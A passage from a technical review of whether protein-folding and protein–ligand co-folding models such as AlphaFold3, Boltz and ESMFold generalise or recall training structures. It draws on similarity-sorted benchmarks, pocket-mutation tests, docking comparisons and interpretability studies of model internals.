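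So the six generators do more than paste known domains together. Their outputs often resemble known domains loosely. Half of Chroma's, for example, matched a known domain at a similarity threshold of 0.5, but only 3.0% did at 0.7. The unmatched structures aren't necessarily new folds, since some may be distorted copies of known folds and others may be shapes that no real protein could hold. For three of the generators, including Chroma, AlphaFold3's confidence was high for only 14–28% of the structures after another program had assigned them sequences.

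AlphaFold3 is also an imperfect test of this. Orr and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 is biased toward familiar geometry. If AlphaFold3 shares that bias, a filter based on it may reject a new fold that would work in the laboratory. It can also approve structures that are mostly copied. It gave 466 of the 500 RetFold structures a passing average score. In those 466, confidence averaged 79.1 for the copied domains and only 43.1 for the new connecting helices, so the copied domains had raised the overall average.

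### What "new fold" can mean

RetFold's full-chain structures are new combinations of known domains. Such combinations can be useful, since evolution also makes proteins by rearranging domains. But to claim a new fold, a researcher needs to show that a single domain has an internal arrangement unlike the known ones.

Fold categories overlap even for single domains. With the known-domain score, 30% of domains had a match of at least 0.5 in a different fold category. Some of those matches are real similarities, so Xu and colleagues treat their false-positive rates as upper limits. Removing one fold category from a model's training data can therefore leave closely similar structures in it. Training OpenFold on a single kind of local structure is a more convincing test than removing a few families, because no helical protein closely matches a sheet.

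A fold can also be new to a model but already known to science, as RfaH's alternative fold was for CFold. BCCIPα's fold was new to both, and the models predicted it incorrectly, but its MSA also supported the wrong fold. A fairer test of coevolution would use proteins that have a fold unlike any in the training data and many relatives that all share that fold. The MSA would then support the new fold, while memorization would bias the model toward one from its training data.

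## Do models that place drugs in proteins follow physics or remembered poses?

Coevolution can help a model fold an unfamiliar protein, but it helps little in predicting where a new drug will bind, because the drug has no evolutionary history with its target. A model that places drugs must therefore rely on measured examples, physics or both.

A *co-folding model* predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. Its inputs are the protein's sequence and the chemical structure of the small molecule, or *ligand*. AlphaFold3 is the best known, and Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 have similar designs. All four are diffusion models that start from random atom positions. *Docking*, the older method, needs a protein structure as input. A docking program tries many positions for the ligand in the protein's binding site, or *pocket*, and ranks them by an approximate physical energy.

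The position and shape of the bound ligand is its *pose*. Researchers usually count a predicted pose as correct if its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the measured pose is below 2 Å:

RMSD = √((1/N) Σ dᵢ²)

Here N is the number of atoms in the ligand, ignoring hydrogen, and dᵢ is the distance between atom i's predicted and measured positions. A pose can meet the threshold even when part of the ligand is misplaced. If 20 of a ligand's 25 atoms are exactly right and the other five, in a flipped ring, are each 4 Å off, the RMSD is 1.8 Å and the pose counts as correct. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a co-folding model from the company Genesis Molecular AI, shows real examples of predicted poses with RMSDs under 2 Å in which a flipped ring loses an important contact with the protein.

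### A benchmark sorted by similarity

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on 2,600 protein–ligand complexes, a benchmark they call Runs N' Poses. Laboratories released all of these structures after 30 September 2021, the cutoff for the models' training data. For each complex, the researchers searched the earlier structures for the closest match, using

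similarity = pocket coverage × pose overlap

Pocket coverage is the share of amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. Pose overlap compares the two ligands' volumes and the positions of chemical features, such as charged groups, after laying one ligand over the other. The similarity score multiplies the two, so 90% pocket coverage and 80% pose overlap give 72 out of 100. A ligand with a very different shape in the same pocket might have a pose overlap of 30%, which gives 27. The calculation requires the measured pose, so researchers can use it to sort test cases afterward, but chemists can't use it to judge in advance how familiar a new case is.

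For all four models, the share of correct predictions rose with similarity. This held when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each group of similar ones, and also when they picked the best of each model's 25 predictions by comparing them with the measured structure. So the models failed in unfamiliar cases mainly because they rarely generated a correct pose, though they also often failed to rank the best one first.

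To check whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder, the researchers used the docking program Glide to put ligands back into the measured protein structures. Glide did about equally well at every level of similarity, which shows that the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is not unusually difficult. Its scores don't show that docking is better, because Glide had the unrealistic advantage of receiving the exact shape of the protein with the ligand bound.

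Škrinjar and colleagues also built a retrieval baseline. It takes the most similar training complex, models the new protein on the old one, positions the new ligand by aligning the part it shares with the old ligand, and then shifts any overlapping atoms. Judged by RMSD alone, the baseline came close to AlphaFold3 on familiar complexes. It fell further behind when a correct prediction also had to reproduce the distances between ligand and protein atoms, so AlphaFold3 does more than copy a ligand's position. The comparison also favors the baseline, which used the measured structure to choose its training complex and its best pose.

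#### Why earlier checks missed the overlap

Developers had tried to keep near-duplicates out of their tests. AlphaFold3's validation used two thresholds, 40% sequence identity for proteins and 85% similarity for ligand fingerprints, which are lists of the small chemical fragments in a molecule. But two proteins of one family can share less than 40% of their sequence and still have the same fold, pocket and way of binding a ligand. Two ligands with different outer groups can have quite different fingerprints while their cores sit in the pocket the same way. Pocket coverage and pose overlap detect both kinds of match.

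Date cutoffs did not solve the problem either. All the ligands in Runs N' Poses were newer than the training data, but three quarters of them had a similarity above 50 to something in it. The same was true of 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an earlier benchmark on which co-folding models had scored very well.

Most failures involved the ligand, typically one that binds a familiar pocket in an unfamiliar pose. The models usually found the right pocket, and about nine in ten predictions got the arrangement of its amino acids roughly right. Even among complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with its closest training match.

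The models did somewhat better on cofactors, the helper molecules that many enzymes need, and on molecules resembling amino acids or nucleotides. These account for most of the successes at low similarity. They appear in many different pockets in the training data, whereas a typical drug appears in one or a few. Variety in the training data seems to help more than volume, as it did in Queiruga and colleagues' models of a loaded string. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on data up to June 2023, including more than 25,000 additional entries from the public structure database. The added entries made many test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 did not do noticeably better on those that remained unfamiliar.

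### Ruining the binding site

If a model follows physics, a ligand should leave a pocket that can no longer hold it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this with counterfactual inputs. They began with CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, bound to ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Eleven amino acids touch the ATP. The researchers changed all eleven in three ways:

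- They stripped the pocket by replacing each amino acid with glycine, the smallest one.
- They packed it by replacing each with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repelled by water.
- They inverted it by replacing each with one of very different size and polarity.

Researchers gave altered protein sequences to AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, and ran physics-based simulations to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

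| Pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All four find the measured binding mode |
| Stripped | 42% | All four keep it |
| Packed | 0% | Two keep ATP fully inside, two shift it but stay near the pocket |
| Inverted | 0% | ATP stays in the original site, mostly in a similar pose |

The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test with an inhibitor bound to MEK1, a protein in a cancer-related signaling chain. Three of the four models kept nearly the same pose through all three changes, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unchanged protein. Although this exact complex was not in the training data, a similar pocket was, and the closest match had a similarity of 46 on the Runs N' Poses scale.

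For a broader test, the team altered 285 complexes from a standard docking set compiled in 2016 and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, 78% had the correct pose when the protein was unchanged. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still had the original pose, depending on the type of change. So the mutations eliminated between a third and a half of the original poses. A model that follows physics would have lost far more of them, at least in packed and inverted pockets, but a model that ignores the pocket's chemistry would have lost fewer.

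#### What should a model do with a protein that cannot bind?

A co-folding model cannot output "this ligand does not bind." It must put the ligand somewhere, and its training examples are measured structures in which the ligand was present. When the ligand does not bind, the old pocket might still be a reasonable prediction, as the most likely place. The stripped pocket is a particularly weak test because ATP remained bound 42% of the time in the simulation, held by contacts with the protein's backbone.

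This defense doesn't explain why atoms of the ligand and the protein overlapped in several packed and inverted pockets. A model that had learned how atoms repel each other should have avoided that wherever it put the ligand. But removing overlaps does not make a model general. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that uses physics-inspired forces to steer atoms apart as it generates a structure, fixed most such errors in Runs N' Poses, but its accuracy still fell just as much on unfamiliar complexes.

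The models' inputs are another possible cause. Changing eleven amino acids hardly affects which relatives a database search finds, so the MSA and any templates probably stay the same. The model then receives strong evidence that the protein is a normal member of its family, along with a sequence that differs in eleven places. As with AlphaFold's errors on BCCIPα, family resemblance could cause the mistake without any stored complex. Masters and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of related training examples and how strongly a prediction responded to the mutations, although we would expect one if the models were simply memorizing.

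Changing the ligand produced more varied results. Masters and colleagues blocked the hydrogen-bonding groups on glucose one by one with methyl groups. AlphaFold3 gradually moved the molecule out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 was slow to respond. Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 may have reacted to the unfamiliar molecule rather than to its weaker binding.

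These tests show that the models often place a molecule without regard to whether the local contacts can support it, but they don't show that every pose comes from lookup. After one of the changes to CDK2, for instance, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 kept ATP in the wrong place but stacked its flat ring against a newly introduced tryptophan, a favorable contact absent from the original pocket.

### Sampling what a model has learned

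A diffusion model can produce many structures from the same input, because each run uses different random numbers. The share of runs that end in a given structure is the model's estimate of its probability. A researcher would need about 100,000 runs to see a structure with a probability of one in 100,000.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found a shortcut by adapting a method from molecular simulation to Boltz-2. The procedure keeps the early part of one run, slightly changes the random numbers in the rest, and generates a new structure. It accepts the new structure with probability

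min(1, e^(V(old) − V(new)))

where V is a penalty that grows in regions the search has already visited often. A new structure whose penalty is higher by 2 has about a 14% chance of acceptance, so the search drifts toward rare structures. Weighting each accepted structure by e^V then undoes the bias and recovers the probabilities of the original model.

Some of the rare structures seem to reflect real physics. The bacterial protein EF-Tu has a compact form and an open form, both present in the training data. Without any ligand, Boltz-2 connected them through a half-open intermediate that resembles no training structure. One standard set of physical energy formulas has an energy minimum at that intermediate, but a second shows only a change of slope there, so the support is partial. For the enzyme Src, Boltz-2 generated only the inactive form, but the parts that varied most were the ones that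 move when the enzyme switches on.

Boltz-2 predicted probabilities much less accurately than shapes. Chignolin, a designed protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 assigned it a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. EF-Tu has an open measured structure when it binds the small molecule GDP, but Boltz-2 assigned the open form a 0.0009% chance, even though physical energies did not clearly disfavor it. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned physical movements but strongly overweights states close to the crystal structures in its training data.

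To examine memorization directly, Hasyim computed the Runs N' Poses similarity for every sampled pose instead of only the measured one. The three complexes tested gave three different results:

| Complex | Correct pose sampled? | Relation to training poses |
|---|---|---|
| 8A3A | Yes, as the dominant pose | The correct pose is itself close to a training pose |
| 8CJG | Yes, with a 74% chance | The correct pose is far from any training pose |
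| 8C3U | No, all sampled poses are 20–28 Å off | The wrong poses are much closer to training poses than the correct one is |

A model would predict the same pose for 8A3A whether it relied on memory or physics, so that result can't distinguish the two. Boltz-2 predicted the correct pose for 8CJG with no evident neighbor in its training data to copy, while the prediction for 8C3U seems to have been pulled toward remembered poses. Three hand-picked complexes can't show how common each case is.

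Hasyim also sampled the MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues had used, which was released before Boltz-2's later training cutoff. Besides the measured pose, the model gave a 7.9% probability to a second pose that the physical energies did not support. In that pose, part of the inhibitor sits where many nucleotide-bound MEK1 structures have a similar polar group. Hasyim tentatively suggests that the model took the position from those structures. If so, it combined known pieces into a wrong pose.

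### Hundreds of new ligands for one protein

The best favorable evidence comes from a drug discovery project. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared three co-folding models with the docking program DOCK3.7. They had 551 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein and a possible antiviral target, and made the comparison on the 489 ligands with clear enough measurements.

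AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 53% and docking 40%. AlphaFold3's errors did not correlate meaningfully with a ligand's similarity to the nearest training ligand. It placed some ligands within 1 Å even though they lacked the chemical core shared by many known ligands. Boltz-2 did worse than AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 even though its later training cutoff could have included more Mac1 structures, so access to more similar structures did not guarantee a better result.

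This result does not necessarily contradict Runs N' Poses, because Kim and colleagues measured similarity on the ligands alone. Every ligand binds to the same pocket, for which up to 326 earlier ligands were public. Ligands with different fingerprints can still bind there in much the same pose. Most of the new ligands also belong to four chemical groups. The study did not include a baseline that transplants known Mac1 poses, which would show how much of the 70% requires more than copying them. Still, reliable interpolation among known poses may be what a chemist needs when improving ligands for a well-studied protein.

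AlphaFold3 did worse at predicting how the protein itself moves. Some ligands twist part of Mac1's backbone or push a loop open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold3 predicted 4 of 19 twisted structures and none of 20 open ones, but it often still placed the ligand correctly. A method that worked out the pose from contacts between the ligand and the protein should have been more sensitive to the shape of the pocket.

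Kim and colleagues then tested whether the models could distinguish molecules that bind from those that do not, which is close to a natural version of the mutation test. They used molecules that laboratories had already tested after large docking searches against three other proteins. The percentages are how often a randomly chosen binder scores better than a randomly chosen non-binder, so guessing gives 50%.

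| Target | Docking score | AlphaFold3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 78.8% | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | about 71% | 46.4% | about 71% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 76.5% | 60.5% | 68.1% |

Docking had selected these molecules, which may favor it in the comparison. Still, AlphaFold3's confidence score performed close to chance for two of the three proteins. The score estimates whether a pose is accurate, not whether the molecule binds, so a high score is reassuring only if the molecule is already known to bind. Boltz-2's separate component for predicting binding strength did much better.

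#### Receptors from unfamiliar families

In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) ran Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large group of drug targets in cell membranes. The receptors came from families absent from the model's training data. Boltz-1x predicted the receptors well, but its top-ranked pose placed only 37% of the ligands within 2.5 Å of the correct position. The ligand errors showed no clear trend with sequence identity or ligand fingerprints, but this is weak evidence against memorization because those measures missed much of the overlap in Runs N' Poses.

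Comparing Boltz-2 with Boltz-1x is more informative. Boltz-2's training data included 73 of the 253 complexes, and its improvement over Boltz-1x was concentrated in those. On the other 180, the two models did not differ significantly. They also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training data, but the result agrees with what Škrinjar and colleagues found.

Many of the worst errors involved *allosteric* ligands, which bind away from a protein's main site. Boltz-1x often placed them in the main pocket instead. *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, a commentary on co-folding methods, reports the same failure for Boltz-2 on an allosteric test set from AstraZeneca. A bias toward the main site is plausible because the public database has hundreds of structures with ligands there and only a few with allosteric ligands.

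Physical methods could correct some of the other errors. In 84 cases, Boltz-1x had found roughly the right place but the wrong pose. Docking into its predicted receptor recovered a good pose among the top five in 45 of those cases, so the predicted receptor was often good enough for a physical calculation to find a pose that the model had missed. Some members of the team work at Schrödinger, which sells the docking programs they used, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

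### Comparisons with docking, and newer models

On average, AI methods now place ligands better than docking programs do. *PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods on structures released from 2022 onward. In its harder test, cross-docking, a docking program receives the protein in a shape measured with a different ligand, as is usual in drug discovery. SurfDock, a neural network designed for docking, placed 77% of the ligands within 2 Å, and AlphaFold3 placed about 69%. GNINA, the best method in the physics-based group, placed 54%.

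Most of the test proteins had familiar pockets. When Jiang and colleagues separated 96 proteins with familiar pockets from 13 with unfamiliar ones, average RMSD changed as follows:

| Method | Receives the pocket's location? | Familiar pockets | Unfamiliar pockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | No | 2.36 Å | 5.72 Å |
| Protenix | No | 2.53 Å | 6.30 Å |
| Uni-Mol Docking V2 | Yes | 2.08 Å | 3.04 Å |
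| SurfDock | Yes | 1.56 Å | 2.39 Å |

Traditional docking programs such as Glide did about equally well on both groups, and they beat most of the AI methods on unfamiliar pockets. Some of the difference comes from the task. Docking programs are given the pocket's location, while a co-folding model has to find it and can be 20 Å off if it chooses the wrong pocket. A few such errors raise the average error a lot. The sample is also small, at thirteen proteins. But SurfDock was trained on measured complexes too, and its smaller decline suggests that training on examples does not by itself limit a model to familiar cases.

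To help its model Pearl generalize, Genesis Molecular AI added artificial complexes to the training data, using physics-based methods to combine known proteins with many different virtual ligands. A smaller version of the model became steadily more accurate as the share of artificial complexes, drawn from a set of 582,065, increased. Dobles and colleagues report that the full model placed 85.2% of ligands correctly on recent Runs N' Poses complexes, against 74.4% for AlphaFold3, counting the best of five predictions and requiring physically plausible poses. Pearl also led in the least familiar group of complexes.

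That lead is hard to interpret because the Runs N' Poses similarity scores count only measured structures, so a complex in the least familiar group could still closely resemble an artificial one in Pearl's training data. Pearl may have learned more general rules of binding, or it may be interpolating between many more training examples, some of them generated with the help of physics. Retraining it without the artificial complexes closest to each test case would help to distinguish these explanations. Dobles and colleagues acknowledge that memorization persists. In one of their examples, Pearl puts an inhibitor of a SARS-CoV-2 enzyme in a part of the binding site where training ligands sit, instead of the part where it was measured. *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* notes that the accuracy of both Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold3, still drops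 sharply on unfamiliar complexes.

Co-folding models may contain more general information about pockets than their poses show. In *zPocket*, Portnoi, Keys and colleagues (2026) built a test set called PocketWatch from binding sites with no record before 2024. They trained a probe on the activations of an unchanged co-folding model to mark the amino acids that form a pocket. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.05, the probe scored 0.803 on new pockets that mostly overlapped known ones and 0.327 on those with less than 20% overlap. Despite this steep drop, the probe beat the other pocket finders tested at every level of overlap, including two that the team retrained on the same data.

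## What has been found inside protein models?

Researchers have looked for mechanisms inside several protein models, most closely in ESMFold, a folding model from Meta. Unlike AlphaFold2, ESMFold receives only the protein's own sequence and no MSA, so any information it uses about the protein's relatives must already be in its weights.

ESMFold has three parts:

- A language model, ESM-2, turns the sequence into a list of numbers for each amino acid. It trained on filling in hidden amino acids in natural sequences and saw no structures.
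- A *folding trunk* of 48 blocks works on two sets of numbers. The sequence representation has one list for each amino acid, and the pairwise representation has one list for each pair. Each block updates both and can pass information between them.
- A structure module converts the trunk's final output into positions in space.

With this design, the language model could store information about protein families while the trunk computes shapes from it in a general way.

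### Transplanting a hairpin

A *beta hairpin* is two strands that lie side by side, run in opposite directions and join at a tight turn. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find where in ESMFold's trunk a hairpin forms. They ran the model on a donor protein with a hairpin and a target protein with two helices joined by a turn. They then replaced the target's activations with the donor's across a region of 15 to 20 amino acids. They also patched helices into hairpin proteins.

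Replacing both representations in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. The researchers then returned to the 4,000 or so successful pairs and replaced one representation in one block at a time:

| Representation replaced | Blocks where it works | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0 to 7 | about 40%, at block 0 |
| Pairwise | about 25 onward | about 20%, near block 35 |

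The best single replacement therefore worked in about 16% of all the original attempts.

The information that makes a region a hairpin seems to start in the sequence representation and move into the pairwise one. In each block, a pathway combines the numbers for two amino acids, using products and differences, and adds the result to the list for that pair. When Lu and colleagues disabled this pathway in the early blocks, patching the sequence representation almost never produced a hairpin. Disabling it only after block 12 made no difference.

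### Charge first, distance later

The information that moves into the pairwise representation includes electric charge. In real hairpins, opposite charges on facing strands often help hold the strands together. Lu and colleagues found the pattern for charge by subtracting the average activations of negatively charged amino acids from those of positively charged ones. They then steered helical proteins by adding this pattern along one helix and subtracting it along the other. Doing this in the early blocks turned some helix pairs into hairpins.

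In a control experiment, steering both strands of existing hairpins toward the same charge moved them apart by about 10 Å on average. In very short proteins, the distance between strands changed smoothly as the steering grew stronger. The change began at about 0.4 standard deviations of the natural variation in charge, so it did not require pushing the network far outside its normal range.

In the later blocks, the pairwise representation becomes something like a table of distances. A simple probe could predict the distance between two amino acids from it with an R² of about 0.9. Steering pairs of amino acids toward 5.5 Å, a typical spacing between facing strands, also produced hairpins, mostly when applied in the middle and late blocks. When the researchers scaled up the whole pairwise representation just before the structure module, the predicted protein expanded, but scaling up the sequence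 representation had almost no effect.

An earlier version, *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026), covered only that model. The later version adds OpenFold and Boltz-1, which both receive an MSA, and finds the same two stages in each. Lu and colleagues also fitted a linear conversion between the models' pairwise representations and used it to patch hairpins from OpenFold and Boltz-1 into ESMFold. At the best block, this worked about 15% of the time for OpenFold hairpins and 10% for Boltz-1 hairpins, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. But the three models learned from many of the same measured structures, so their activations could be similar because they memorized the same examples as well as because they use the same method.

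These experiments are good evidence against pure copying. A network that recognized a whole protein and reproduced its stored structure would not respond smoothly to a change in charge that matches no real sequence. But many hairpins in the training data have opposite charges facing each other, so a network could still have learned a statistical association between such charges and hairpins without learning how electric forces work.

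The altered structures are also hard to check against nature. ESMFold predicted them with low confidence, some had overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain, and a design program could not find sequences that would fold into them.

### What the trunk adds

For *Structure, Not Sequence* (October 2026), Liu, Fan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five blocks of the same trunk. To find out what the trunk contributes, they trained probes on ESM-2's final activations, first alone and then together with the trunk's features. The scores below measure ranking, as in the tests of binders and non-binders, so guessing gives 0.5.

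| What the probe predicts | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two amino acids touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether an amino acid binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Whether it belongs to an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether it is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk mostly adds information about relations between amino acids. Strand direction is a good test of this because distance alone predicts it barely better than chance (0.511). For properties of single amino acids, the trunk adds little or nothing, even for burial, where there was plenty of room to improve.

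Liu and colleagues also tested whether features in one block drive features in the next block they studied. They removed a feature and measured the change in a later one that it seemed to influence. For comparison, they made an artificial change of the same size that was equally aligned with the later feature. Removing the feature had 1.42 times as much effect as this control in the sequence representation and 1.64 times as much in the pairwise one. With a looser control, matched only for size, the ratios were 57 and 32. The links between features are therefore probably real, but much weaker than the looser control suggests.

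Another control shows that a feature can seem to track structure when it mostly tracks a type of amino acid. One feature picked out the places where cells attach sugars to proteins, with a score of 0.950. These sugars attach to asparagine, and when the researchers compared asparagines only with other asparagines, the score fell to 0.563. When they used this control to choose the feature, they found a better detector, which scored 0.782.

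The study's negative result concerns whole proteins. Liu and colleagues summarized each protein by its features and checked whether the proteins with the most similar summaries had the same fold or enzyme class. The trunk's features scored between 0.084 lower and 0.082 higher than ESM-2's, depending on how the researchers combined the features of single amino acids, so they claim no advantage. The test was also too easy to reveal an advantage, because similar sequences were often enough to find a correct match. In 2,243 of the 2,378 fold searches, a correct match had more than 50% of its sequence identical to the query.

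### What the language model stores

If the trunk computes shapes, it still needs information about which amino acids belong together. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2 and found that it represents a protein with a mix of generic features and features specific to particular protein families. We would expect family-specific features if the model had stored something about each family, but finding them does not show what the model uses them for.

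*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) compares three explanations of how ESM-2 predicts contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch. The model might have learned the physics of folding. It might recognize a protein's family and recall a stored set of contacts for that family. Or it might store statistics about pairs of *motifs* (short stretches of sequence) that tend to touch each other and that different families could share.

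The researchers first measured what ESM-2 had learned about coevolution. They changed each amino acid in a sequence to each of the 20 types and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every other position. If changing position 12 strongly alters the prediction at position 47, the model treats the two as linked. On average, 80% of the strongest links between distant parts of a chain were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model fitted to each family's MSA. ESM-2 received no MSA, so its weights must contain much of the information that an MSA supplies to AlphaFold2.

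Liu and colleagues' probe on ESM-2 used only the final list of numbers for each amino acid, and it predicted contacts poorly. Zhang and colleagues obtained accurate contacts from the same model by perturbing it, and a standard tool that reads its attention patterns did better still, at 87%. Much of the trunk's apparent gain in Liu and colleagues' results may therefore come from making stored contacts easier to read.

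#### Motifs or whole families?

To test whether the model matches pairs of motifs or whole families, Zhang and colleagues hid everything in a protein except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch each other. They then gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments was about three times as effective at restoring the predicted contacts as revealing the same number at random. They reasoned that a model that matched whole families should have done about equally well with amino acids revealed at random.

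The contacts often appeared suddenly. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 extra amino acids were visible beside each segment, but recovered it completely with 14. Zhang and colleagues favor motif pairs as the explanation, though they acknowledge that an unbroken stretch of sequence may also help the model recognize the full protein.

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside a smaller version of ESM-2 during two of these jumps. In the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two more amino acids raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. The researchers used patching to find which sparse autoencoder features caused the jump. Keeping just 2,401 combinations of feature and position, or 0.022% of the total, preserved 70% of the higher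 score.

Features in an early layer responded to short patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions further along the chain, while features in later layers responded to particular domains or families. When Nainani and colleagues set a motif feature back to its value from before the jump, some family features changed, and passing on only the change in those family features altered the contact score. They call this motif-gated recognition because family features depend on earlier motif features.

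These results revive the idea that ESM-2 recognizes protein families, which Zhang and colleagues had argued against. The two studies are compatible if ESM-2 can recognize a family from just a few short motifs. That would also explain why predicted contacts appear suddenly when one more amino acid completes a motif.

In one layer, removing features for MetXA's own family eliminated about 10% of the effect that the researchers could measure there, while removing features labeled for other families eliminated 38%. The model therefore isn't simply retrieving one stored set of contacts for each family. Nainani and colleagues suggest that it cross-checks related folds. The labels may also be too narrow, since a feature that responds most strongly to one family could represent something that several families share. With only two proteins tested, it's difficult to tell whether either explanation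 is right.

#### Would it fit?

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much storage the family explanation would require. A protein of 256 amino acids has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 possible combinations of amino acids. For about 20,000 known families, that comes to

20,000 × 32,640 × 400 ≈ 261 billion numbers

This is far more than the 3 billion weights in the ESM-2 model in the study. But most pairs of positions never touch. If each position has at most four contacts, each family has only about 512 pairs to store, and the total falls to about 4 billion. ESM-2's accuracy levels off at around 3 billion weights, so the model could plausibly store most of these statistics, especially if families share motifs. The estimate shows only that such storage is possible.

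### Between lookup and physics

Recognizing a family and recalling its contacts goes beyond plain lookup because the model computes a structure rather than retrieving a finished one. It applies learned statistics about which positions go together to a sequence that may be new, and produces a shape that fits. This can work for a new member of a known family even if nobody has measured the structure of a close relative. If families share motif pairs, a model could also combine familiar pairs into an unfamiliar fold, which would be recombination.

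What ESM-2 has learned still falls short of the physics of folding. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy depends strongly on how many related sequences were in its training data. A model that had learned the physics should not need those sequences, because the forces between atoms act on any chain, whether or not it has relatives.

The difference shows up when part of a protein is missing. Cells can make several versions of a protein, called *isoforms*, from one gene. Zhang and colleagues collected 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded domain. One is myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein in muscle, without its first two helices. ESMFold predicted almost the same shape for the rest of the chain as it has in the complete protein, with an RMSD of 0.81 Å. That shape would leave water-repelling amino acids exposed where the missing helices normally sit, so the real chain would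 probably unfold or clump together.

AlphaFold2 made the same mistake, so the problem is not limited to language models. Nobody has measured these isoforms' structures, and the evidence that the predictions are wrong comes from the chemistry of the exposed patches. Still, the predictions resemble the models' failures on fold-switching proteins, for which the models often predicted only the more familiar structure. The trunk is sensitive to charge in a hairpin, but that sensitivity evidently does not cover everything that makes a protein stable.

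### Do the mechanisms work on unfamiliar proteins?

Most of these findings come from familiar proteins. Every protein in Zhang and colleagues' contact experiments had more than 1,000 related sequences. Lu and colleagues took their proteins from the public structure database and did not sort them by similarity to ESMFold's training data. They trained and tested their probes on different hairpin proteins, but this tests whether the probes generalize, not whether ESMFold does.

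One mechanism works even on sequences with no relatives. Many proteins contain the same segment twice. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two newer protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden amino acid in one of the copies. The models were right more than 99% of the time even in random, artificial sequences. Parts of the network find the matching position in the other copy and reproduce its amino acid. This mechanism is general, although it works by copying from the input.

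Accuracy was about 79% for natural repeats that had drifted apart through mutation. The models also used neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. The components that handled these imperfect repeats could also handle exact ones, but the reverse was not true. But completing a repeat is much easier than folding a protein, because the answer is already in the sequence.

Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing near and distant proteins in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*. They trained probes to predict amino acids from each layer of models in two families, ESM-2 and ProGen2. They compared familiar proteins with proteins from DNA collected in the environment, which were less than 30% identical to anything in UniProt, the database behind most of the models' training data. The errors were similar for both sets in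 the early layers but fell much faster for the familiar proteins in the deeper layers.

This fits the idea that early layers detect general patterns and deeper ones recognize families, as Nainani and colleagues found in their two proteins. But the environmental sequences may simply be harder to predict. Joeres and colleagues also got mixed results on artificial proteins, and they do not think closeness to the training data explains how the layers behave in general. They also did not change any activations to see what the models use.

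*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about what they do. Using proteins held out of training, the researchers added a pattern associated with a function to the model's internal record of a folded protein that lacked that function. The model then attributed RNA binding to 76% of the proteins given the RNA-binding pattern, but ATP binding to only 9% of those given the ATP-binding pattern. Random patterns of the same size never had this effect. However, held-out proteins can still have close relatives in the training data, and these tests concern how the model describes function, not how it finds a fold.

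No published study appears to have compared causal mechanisms inside a folding trunk on near and distant proteins. To do this with ESMFold, researchers would need to measure each protein's distance from both the sequences that trained ESM-2 and the structures that trained the trunk. They could then choose near and distant proteins that ESMFold predicts equally well, so that a difference in accuracy would not confuse the comparison, and repeat the interventions on both groups:

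| Intervention | Expected with a general mechanism | Expected with family recall |
|---|---|---|
| Steer charge by a fixed amount | Similar changes in shape in both groups | Weaker or less regular changes in distant proteins |
| Remove family-specific features | Most contacts remain in both groups | Many contacts disappear in near proteins |
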